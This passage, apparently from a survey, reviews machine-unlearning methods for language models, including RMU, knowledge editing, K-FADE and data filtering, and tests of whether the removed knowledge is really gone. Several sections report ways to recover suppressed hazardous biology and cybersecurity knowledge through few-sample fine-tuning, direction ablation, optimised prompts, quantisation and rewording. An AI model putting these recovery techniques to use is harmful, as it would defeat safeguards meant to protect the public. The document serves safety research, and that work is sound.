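These methods need a forget set that contains the text the model should stop producing, but nobody can list every dangerous question and answer about weapons. Li and colleagues wanted to suppress the whole subject using a sample of documents and none of the WMDP test questions. Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the model's activations on hazardous text.

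Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations at token $t$ in one chosen layer of the model under edit, and $h_0(t)$ the activations at the same place in the original. For a text of $L$ tokens, the two parts of the loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

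and the total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The vector $u$ is a random direction that stays the same throughout training, and the constant $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. If training succeeded completely, every token of hazardous text would produce the same activations, and the later layers would have nothing to work with. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were.

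The forget sets were biology papers and a filtered collection of files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. Changing three neighbouring layers was enough, which saves memory. The table gives the 2024 results, with percentages in the first three columns and an MT-Bench score for conversation quality, out of 10.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
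|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

This result was far better than those of earlier methods. Of three earlier methods, the most effective on biology lowered Zephyr-7B's score only to 43.8%. It also reduced the model's MT-Bench score to 1.43, which means the model could barely hold a conversation.

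Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. This explains why RMU hardly changed the chemistry score when Liu and colleagues compared it with their prompt-corrupting guard.

The small drop in MMLU also doesn't reflect the larger loss in subjects close to the forbidden ones. The edited Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security. General Wikipedia articles provide little training information about which virology is harmless. Li and colleagues had collected harmless papers on the same subjects to provide it, but RMU worked better without them, because training on such similar text retaught the model some of the unlearned knowledge.

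### Choosing what takes the knowledge's place

A model edited with RMU tends to write gibberish when the forbidden subject comes up. To get a readable reply, a developer can fine-tune the model to answer every question in the forget set with a refusal $\tilde y$, such as "I don't know":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)\right]$$

Unlike gradient ascent, training a model to refuse has a natural end, because the loss is zero once the refusal is certain. But it only teaches the model a new reply to the question and doesn't act directly on the stored fact. The refusals also spread to other questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way said they didn't know the answers to common-sense questions. Developers can train on plausible false answers instead, as Eldan and Russinovich did in their work on Harry Potter,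 but someone has to produce those answers.

Task vectors need no replacement answers. The developer trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, which changes its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_{+}$, and then moves the original the opposite way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{+} - \theta)$$

The task vector is the difference $\theta_{+} - \theta$ between the weights of a copy trained further on a topic and the original weights. Subtracting this vector, scaled by $\lambda$, from the original weights gives the edited model. If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in the copy, then with $\lambda = 1$ it becomes 0.47 in the edited model. The hope is that reversing the changes from learning more about a topic will make the model forget it, but the method does not specify what the model should say instead.

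Knowledge editing is more exact about both the fact and its replacement. Researchers developed it to update facts, such as the name of a president. An early method called ROME treats part of a layer as a memory in which a matrix of weights $W$ turns a key $k$, the activations that stand for a subject, into a value $v$ that leads to the answer. It looks for a small change $\Delta$ such that

$$(W + \Delta)k = v^{*}$$

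where $v^{*}$ leads to the new answer. A later method, AlphaEdit, also restricts $\Delta$ to changes that have no effect on the keys of other knowledge, so that those still produce their old values.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, used this for unlearning by making the new answer a refusal. They tested it on facts Llama-2-7B had learned in its original training and on invented contracts they had taught it by fine-tuning. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the true answer's wording the model reproduced. The first number is for what it should forget and the second for what it should keep.

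| Method | World facts, 40 to forget | Invented contracts, 20 to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.80 |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.18 / 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.94 |

AlphaEdit and WISE did better than the usual unlearning methods on world facts but worse on the invented contracts. The worse result matters because much of the research tests unlearning on invented data. WISE is a borderline case of weight editing because it keeps its edits in a side memory, which someone who held the weights could presumably leave out.

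ROME broke the model because too many separate edits accumulated. When Li, Wang and colleagues combined the questions in groups of five, with one refusal per group, ROME made the model forget 80 facts about as well as AlphaEdit did.

The edited models sometimes gave odd answers. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago." The replies improved when the researchers first had the model write a suitable refusal for each question. Rewording a question brought back some of the old answers, and overlap with the true answers rose from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit and from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE.

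### Redirecting activations towards a refusal

LUNAR, the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), combines RMU's approach with a readable reply. It moves the activations on forget-set questions to where the model already says it can't answer. *TULIP* (2026) sets out the calculation. It starts with reference prompts that the model already declines, such as harmful requests or questions about things that do not exist. The redirection vector is the difference between two averages of the original model's activations:

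$$v = \mathbb{E}_{\text{declined}}\left[a_0(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[a_0(x)\right]$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert a_\theta(x) - a_0(x) - c\,v \rVert + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert a_\theta(x) - a_0(x) \rVert$$

where $a_0$ and $a_\theta$ are one layer's activations before and after the edit. Imagine activations with only two numbers. If the average is (4, 1) for the forget set and (1, 5) for declined prompts, $v$ is (−3, 4). With $c = 1$, a question about Tarn that used to produce (4.2, 0.8) should now produce (1.2, 4.8), close to the questions the model turns down.

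The paper argues that a retrained model would also say that it can't answer, though such a model may well guess instead.

The target can also change how the model behaves on other subjects. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced RMU's random direction with directions that represent concepts inside the model. A direction for truthfulness lowered Zephyr-7B's combined WMDP score from 54.4% to 28.2%, close to the 25.6% from a random direction. It also raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 55.0 to 62.3.

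With a direction for positive sentiment, the edited model labelled 44.9% of negative film reviews as positive, compared with 13.3% before the edit and 16.8% with a random direction. This happened even though the forget sets covered only biology and cybersecurity, and the retain term was supposed to keep everything else unchanged. Benchmarks of general knowledge would probably not have revealed the change, since the MMLU score was only one point lower than with the random direction.

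### Building the retain set into each step

Gradient difference and RMU check a small batch of retained text at each step and correct the weights if they have drifted. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, work out in advance which changes would do the least damage across the whole retain set. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the KL divergence from the original outputs on retained text is approximately

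$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta$$

The matrix $G$ records how sensitive those outputs are to each weight and to each pair of weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, the step that raises this loss most for a given amount of disturbance is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,G^{-1} g$$

with $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Suppose a model has two weights that matter equally for forgetting, so $g = (1, 1)$, but the retained outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, so $G$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $G^{-1}g = (0.01, 1)$, and nearly all the change goes to the second weight. Gradient ascent would change both weights equally and disturb the retained outputs about 25 times as much for the same amount of forgetting.

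$G$ is much too large to store for a real model. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and therefore a trillion pairs of weights. McKinney and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which describes each layer with two smaller matrices, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For this layer, the two matrices have two million entries in total. The method's name, K-FADE, comes from this approximation.

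On WMDP, eight steps were enough for Zephyr-7B. The last column is the average KL divergence per token from the original model's answers to 30,000 everyday instructions.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Change in everyday answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

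K-FADE changes everyday answers only a little over half as much as RMU does, but it does not make the model forget more. Both methods still make the model produce gibberish on some harmless texts that mention viruses or hacking. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that beats RMU on both WMDP and MMLU, but cautions that a low WMDP score alone does not show that a model has forgotten selectively.

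K-FADE's lead is larger on TOFU, where it needed one step. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with 20 authors to forget. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. Model utility combines several measures of performance outside the forget set.

| | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap with true answers, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
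| Gradient difference | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

By the standard measure, K-FADE's answers about the forgotten authors are statistically hard to tell from the reference's. But its answers about the authors it should have remembered lost almost half of their overlap with the true answers. The utility score hides this loss because it averages in questions about real authors and the wider world, which the edit affected much less. Some answers also lost their fluency. When asked about one forgotten author's genre, the model repeated variations of the author's name, while the retrained reference named a genre.

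### The computing cost

An edit adds no computation to later answers, but the developer has to run it on the full model. K-FADE's memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights, and its running time grew roughly in proportion on models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Other researchers have used the same approximation on a model with 52 billion weights, though not for unlearning.

On TOFU, the most precise version took about as long as making the retrained reference model, which would defeat the purpose of unlearning. Faster versions lost some precision. Unlearning should have a much larger advantage when the knowledge comes from a model's original training, which takes far longer to repeat. The developer can also compute the approximation once and reuse it for later deletion requests.

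Further training can undo an edit, and 200 steps brought back nearly all of the biology score. A company that lets customers fine-tune an edited model can partly repair this by adding the edit again:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta' - \theta)$$

Task-vector arithmetic can reapply an unlearning edit by adding its weight changes to a model that has since been trained further. This lowered the biology score again even for models that had trained on part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's edit than with RMU's. It doesn't help once someone else holds the weights.

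### Choosing the forget set

Every method so far starts from a forget set that somebody has already chosen. Choosing one is easy in TOFU because its invented authors appear only in that dataset. But a songwriter who asks a company to stop its model from reproducing a song does not know which training documents contain the lyrics.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* using CLEANSLATE, a benchmark that covers 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. In one collection of training data, they found parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents, including lyrics pages, program code and a restaurant review. Songs can also contain older text. About a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched documents from before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

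The benchmark splits each work into passages of 100 characters and gives the model the 100 characters before each one. A passage counts as extractable if the model then has at least a one in 1,000 chance of reproducing it exactly. Jha and colleagues asked for 50 works to be removed and chose the forget set in several ways. One was to search the training data for keywords. Another was to use the test passages themselves, which is unrealistic but shows what a perfect search could achieve.

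The table averages results from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens it should forget.

| Forget set | Method | Fewer extractable passages, requested works | Fewer, other works | General abilities, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
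| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

No combination removed the requested works without affecting the others. With SimNPO, the keyword search removed a larger share of the other works than of the requested ones. Using the exact passages removed the requested works completely, but the other works still lost about 85% of their extractable passages. Better search is therefore not enough to make these edits precise.

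How bad this is depends on what the developer wants. A company that doesn't want its model to recite any lyrics would hardly mind losing the other songs, and UNDIAL achieved this with almost no average loss of general abilities. The damage from SimNPO is harder to accept, because using the exact passages lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks by 37.6 points. RMU's poor results are less surprising, since its developers designed it to suppress a subject, not to stop word-for-word copying. The forget sets also differed in size, and larger ones meant more training, so differences in their results can't be attributed to the choice of text alone.

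### Use in released models

Li and colleagues proposed that a company could offer an edited model to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is similar but uses classifiers instead of unlearning.

It is unclear whether any major laboratory has used unlearning on a commercial model. Anyone can download the models that Li and colleagues edited with RMU, but these are research releases. Ren and colleagues name two obstacles to wider use: applying the methods at scale and handling one deletion request after another. Each request changes the model's weights again, which may also change its answers to unrelated questions.

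## Is the knowledge gone after the weights are edited?

Suppose a developer edits a model to forget Odile Tarn, and the model now replies that it has no information about Tarn's date of birth. The edit may have removed the date from the weights, or it may have left the date there and only stopped the model from producing it. The reply is the same in both cases, so asking again does not show which one happened.

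Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what removal would mean for a single fact. They take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after the edit. The edit has fully removed the fact if

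$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true year had been 1949 and the training data had reflected that, the edited weights would look no different, apart from the chance variation between any two training runs.

Nobody can calculate whether a large model's weights still contain a fact, so researchers try to recover it from the edited model. If they succeed without supplying the fact themselves, it was still in the weights. A failed attempt could mean that the fact is gone or that they used the wrong method.

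### Retraining on some facts and checking others

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the edited model to see whether the knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it for the first time. If the training text contains the forgotten facts, the result is hard to interpret. The model may have learned them again, and Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline for how many steps that should take.

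They avoid the problem by training the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others. For example, a developer might make a model unlearn the random birth dates of 100 invented people. A tester then fine-tunes the edited model on 80 of the dates and asks four-option questions about the other 20, including Tarn's. Because the dates are random, learning the 80 doesn't help the model work out Tarn's. A model that had really lost the dates would have to guess, and would get about 5 of the 20 right.

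If the model gets 16 of the other 20 dates right, the retraining cannot have taught it those answers, because they were not in the training text. Luck is not a plausible explanation either, since a guesser would do that well less than once in two million attempts. The dates must have stayed in the weights after the edit, and retraining on the 80 must have reversed something the edit had done to all 100, such as making the model less likely to give any date of birth.

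This only works if the facts are independent. If one of the 80 people were Tarn's twin, the training would reveal Tarn's birthday. To check for such leaks, a tester can run the same retraining on a model that never learned any of the facts. Deeb and Roger did this with random birthdays, and their best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The edits used ordinary prose while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so an edit could not pass by disrupting only one format. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, each at a strength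 that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the edited model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the questions may raise its score too. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of facts.

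This figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model gets 18 of the 20 dates right in the invented example and the edited one gets 16, the recovery rate is 16/18, or 89%. But a model that had lost everything would still get 5 right and have a recovery rate of 28%. Counting only correct answers beyond those expected from guessing gives

$$\frac{16 - 5}{18 - 5} \approx 0.85$$

The correction matters mainly when recovery is low. On the random birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model gets nearly all the birthdays right, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25%, so these two edits came close to passing.

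Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but their result is a reason for caution about TOFU, where the model also learns about invented authors through fine-tuning. An edit that does well on TOFU may fail on knowledge from the original training.

The historical dates also returned after a much stronger RMU edit that had pushed accuracy on the retained material down to 25%. This suggests that they didn't return simply because the retain term had kept the edits too weak.

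To see whether the test can detect well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays while only the first half of its layers could change, then unlearned some of them while only the second half could change. Unlearning cut accuracy on those birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test could still miss facts if an edit hid each one in a different part of the model, because reversing the change for some would not restore the rest. The test is also unsuitable for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

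### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the argument for unlearning was that it would be harder to undo than this training. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, using three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was unlearned with RMU, one was unlearned with NPO and a retain term, and one was trained to refuse questions about the same hazardous subjects.

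The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%. The researchers took the model's answer to be whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability, so refusals could not lower its score.

| What the researchers did to the model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Trained it on 5 samples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
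| Trained it on 10 samples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Cancelled a pattern in its activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Removed a small share of its weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Added an optimised text to every question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Read its answers from an earlier layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

Five or ten samples are far too few to teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning. RMU, then the leading method for hazardous knowledge, was easier to undo than refusal training in every case but the last. NPO was harder to undo than RMU. Łucki and colleagues suggest that NPO may unlearn more deeply, but their NPO model also lost six points on MMLU, compared with one for RMU, so some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model.

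The last row shows why RMU had looked thorough. Its developers searched the edited model's activations for the right answers and found almost nothing. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the edit kept the model from using it.

With the optimised text, the RMU model could hold a conversation and picked many more correct options, scoring 53.9%, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident. Someone who wanted detailed help from it would have got less than you would expect from that score.

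### Training on unrelated text, and compression

The ten samples from the retain set contained none of the forgotten knowledge, but they came from neighbouring subjects such as general biology. In 2026, McKinney and colleagues instead fine-tuned edited models on Wikipedia articles. This restored the original biology score for two of the three editing methods they tested, RMU and ELM. ELM trains the model to give harmless, coherent replies about the forbidden subject. Their own method, K-FADE, resisted the Wikipedia text best, but training on harmless biology papers also largely removed its effect. They concluded that none of the three methods is robust to fine-tuning.

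A customer who fine-tunes the edited model to write product descriptions, or a developer who updates it with recent news, could accidentally restore the suppressed knowledge without noticing.

Compression might do the same without any training. To run a model on cheaper hardware, operators often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves only 16 possible values for a weight within its group. Suppose the nearest permitted values are 0.48 and 0.56, and the edit moved a weight from 0.49 to 0.51. Both numbers round to 0.48, so compression undoes the edit to that weight. Edits made up of many tiny changes are the most vulnerable, and they also tend to do the least damage to a model's other abilities. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, list compression among the ways unlearned knowledge can return, though they did not test their own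 method against it.

### Where in the model the edit acts

In the summer of 2024, Arditi and Chughtai spent a few days comparing Zephyr-7B's activations before and after RMU, and reported the results in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. On hazardous requests, the two models' activations were similar up to the layer that RMU targets. At that layer, the edited model's activations suddenly became much larger, as though the model had added a large random vector to them.

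When the researchers stopped the model from adding the two vectors, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, it wrote coherent text again instead of gibberish. It also regained about 71% of its lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. The researchers attributed the rest of the loss to a deeper kind of unlearning.

For biology, that deeper part may not exist. Łucki and colleagues report that cancelling a single direction throughout the model brought the biology score to 54.2%. Allowing a different direction at each layer brought it to the 64.7% in the table, slightly above the original model's score. The knowledge that seemed to have been removed was still in the model, and the cruder method had failed to recover it. Any edit that has been tested only against the methods tried so far could also have left knowledge in place.

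In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained a model on all of TOFU's fictional authors in one language, edited it to forget two of them in one language, and then asked about those two in every language. The edit mainly trained the model to say that it didn't know. Another model judged whether each answer meant the same as the true one, which gives a score out of 100.

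When Qwen2.5-7B had learned about the authors in English, unlearning in English cut its English score from 93 to about 3, while unlearning the same information in German lowered the English score by only 17 points. A company that handled a deletion request only in German would therefore have left most of the information available in English. A model taught in Turkish could answer only 11% of the questions in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score from 99 to about 44.

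Xiang and colleagues' explanation is that the middle layers seem to represent a question in much the same way whatever its language, and the late layers put the result into a particular language. English questions could therefore lead to the same internal representations as Turkish ones, even though the model was bad at expressing the answers in English.

They then compared the activations before and after unlearning. The relationship between languages had barely changed in the early and middle layers, and most of the difference appeared in the late layers. One would expect this if the edit mainly affected how the model expresses an answer. The researchers acknowledge that this is not proof, because similar activations do not show that the model is retrieving the same fact.

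In their last, more direct experiment, they unlearned a different group of authors and measured how this shifted the activations. The shift contained no information about the two target authors. Cancelling it in the original unlearned model still restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B, while random shifts of the same size had a much weaker effect. A shift measured only on English questions also restored some answers in the other languages.

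These percentages are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention by its results on the forgotten facts. But the model had learned those facts through fine-tuning, and facts learned that way had looked easiest to remove in Deeb and Roger's experiment. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different facts and mostly different edits. A fine-tuned fact that does not return after retraining may still return in some other way.

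### Edits that resist retraining

Xiao and colleagues propose an explanation for why retraining undoes edits so easily. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. The dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, while the minor ones reflect more of what is specific to each text.

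Unlearning with gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less along the minor components. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of the change along component $k$ that retraining reverses is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $cT$ is 0.03. A component with a variance of 100 then recovers by 95%, and one with a variance of 1 by only 3%. For the second component to recover by 95% as well, retraining would have to last 100 times as long.

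Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) leaves the dominant components out of the activations when it calculates the forgetting loss, which pushes the edit towards the minor ones. It can be added to existing methods, including MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain parts of each layer as unlike the original outputs as possible. CIR removes dominant components from the gradient instead of the loss.

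The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in per cent on held-out questions in Deeb and Roger's test. Every row except the first is after retraining.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
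| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

The full combination is a large improvement on the 2024 methods. If we count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the edited model got back about 4% of the original's knowledge for biology, 14% for the years and 20% for cybersecurity. Its MMLU score fell by at most 1.3 points.

CIR accounts for most of the improvement, though. On biology, adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered the score after retraining by 29 points, while adding MCU alone lowered it by about 1 point. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the score by another 3 points on biology and nearly 6 on cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of their scores at up to 5.5 points, so if Xiao and colleagues used question sets of similar size, the 3-point drop on biology could be due to chance.

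How well the method works also depends on how many components it leaves out. With two left out, the biology score after retraining was 36.7%, worse than with CIR alone, but with four it was 24.3%. A developer would have to run the whole test several times to find a good setting.

These results don't conflict with McKinney and colleagues' conclusion, which covers only the three methods they tried, but they don't show that the knowledge was removed either. Xiao and colleagues did not test their edits against jailbreaks, which had worked against RMU. Their formula also implies that minor components recover given enough retraining steps. They argue that in practice the retraining signal along these components averages out, so an attacker could not rebuild them reliably. To show that the knowledge was gone, they would also need to compare the effort needed to recover it with the effort needed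 to teach it to a model that never had it.

### Facts that a model can work out

Even if an edit removes a fact completely, the model may still be able to infer it from other facts it knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a Harry Potter example in which a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

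They looked for such chains of supporting facts in two recent open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and measured how many survived unlearning. A chain is only as strong as its weakest fact. If the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.8 that he is Ginny's, the chain has a strength of 0.8. If unlearning lowers the second figure to 0.6 and the model still answers both questions correctly, the chain scores

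$$1 - \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.25$$

A chain scores 1 if the model gets any fact in the chain wrong, because the inference then fails. The final score is an average over the chains for each of 100 target facts.

When the edit covered only the target facts, five common methods scored between 0.56 and 0.84 out of 1 on Qwen and between 0.11 and 0.57 on Gemma, so many chains of supporting facts survived. Unlearning every supporting fact as well broke more chains but could badly damage the model. With gradient ascent on Gemma, the score rose to 1, but accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 81% to zero.

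Wang and colleagues therefore treat the facts as links in a network and calculate which links to remove to break every chain they have found. Removing a link carries a higher penalty when the model has more confidence in it. The method minimizes the total penalty, so it tends to remove facts in which the model has little confidence. With gradient ascent on Gemma, this scored 0.69, compared with 0.55 for unlearning the targets alone, and reasoning accuracy was 70%. The method worked less well for larger forget sets, with the average score on Qwen falling from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

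The score measures whether the supporting facts survive, not whether the model combines them when someone asks about the target. The researchers also chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains, which makes the problem look larger than it would for an average fact.

A retrained model could make the same inference, so this may not be a failure of unlearning by the standard of the retrained reference. But the secret can still leak. If the model forgets Tarn's date of birth but remembers that Tarn turned thirty on 14 March 1987, a user can work out the date. Deeb and Roger's test cannot detect this kind of leak, because it deliberately uses facts that cannot be inferred from one another.

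### When a test is too strong

A test can also appear to find knowledge that the model doesn't have. Suppose an auditor trains a soft prompt of a single vector until the model gives Tarn's date of birth, "14 March 1957". In Llama-2-7B, that vector contains 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 65,536 bits, while specifying one day in a century takes about 16. The vector can hold thousands of dates, so the training may have encoded the answer in the prompt instead of recovering it from the model's weights.

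One way to check this result is to run the same search on a model that never learned about Tarn, or to search for a false date such as 15 March 1957. If either search succeeds just as easily, the original result is not evidence of what the edited model knows. Fine-tuning on the forgotten facts has the same problem, since any capable model will eventually learn them.

This objection does not apply to the strongest results in the literature, because the researchers tested knowledge they had not used in the recovery. Łucki and colleagues optimised their added text on six questions, and it raised the RMU model's accuracy by 24 points on a set of 1,273 questions. A short text fitted to six questions could not contain the answers to the roughly 300 other questions the model now got right.

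A study that changed only the prompts is harder to interpret. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to three models and tried to recover the unlearned answers by rewording the questions. On average, they recovered 51% of the answers about news articles, 31% about Harry Potter and 54% for WMDP's biology questions.

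But the researchers tried several wordings for each question, which on a four-option test helps even a model that knows nothing. Someone making three independent guesses is right at least once 58% of the time, so the WMDP figure is weak evidence of surviving knowledge. The other two figures are stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to guess a specific sum of money or a character's name by chance. All three are also higher than an outsider could count on getting, because the researchers used the original model to decide which wordings to try.

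Unlearning tends to be either too weak or too destructive, which is the dilemma in their title. They saved each model at five points during unlearning and measured how many forgotten answers they could recover and how often the model wrote irrelevant or meaningless text. None of the six methods did well on both measures. With NPO, longer training made the answers harder to recover but produced more nonsense. RMU did less damage, but further training hardly reduced the number of answers they could recover.

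Zhang, Qian and colleagues attribute the damage to losses that penalise every word in the forget set equally. A question about when someone was killed contains the person's name, which the model should forget, but also "when" and "did", which it needs for almost everything else. The damage looks more like a defect of these losses than a limit of editing itself. The combination of CIR and MCU, developed after their tests, kept general knowledge almost intact and resisted retraining far better than RMU, but nobody has reported whether it also withstands reworded questions.

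## Can knowledge be kept out of the weights in the first place?

Guards and weight edits both start from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. A developer who knows before training what to leave out can instead remove the relevant documents from the training data. The resulting model is close to the retrained reference that unlearning is meant to approximate, so it is a baseline for judging guards and edits.

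### Leaving out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data to try to keep out the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They used a language model to compile a list of indicative terms from the WMDP forget set, and the strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

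O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the test they used to measure the effect. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a score well above the 25% expected from guessing can come from test-taking tricks. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss on unrelated subjects.

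The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers from the forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected after training with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is an edit related to RMU that pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

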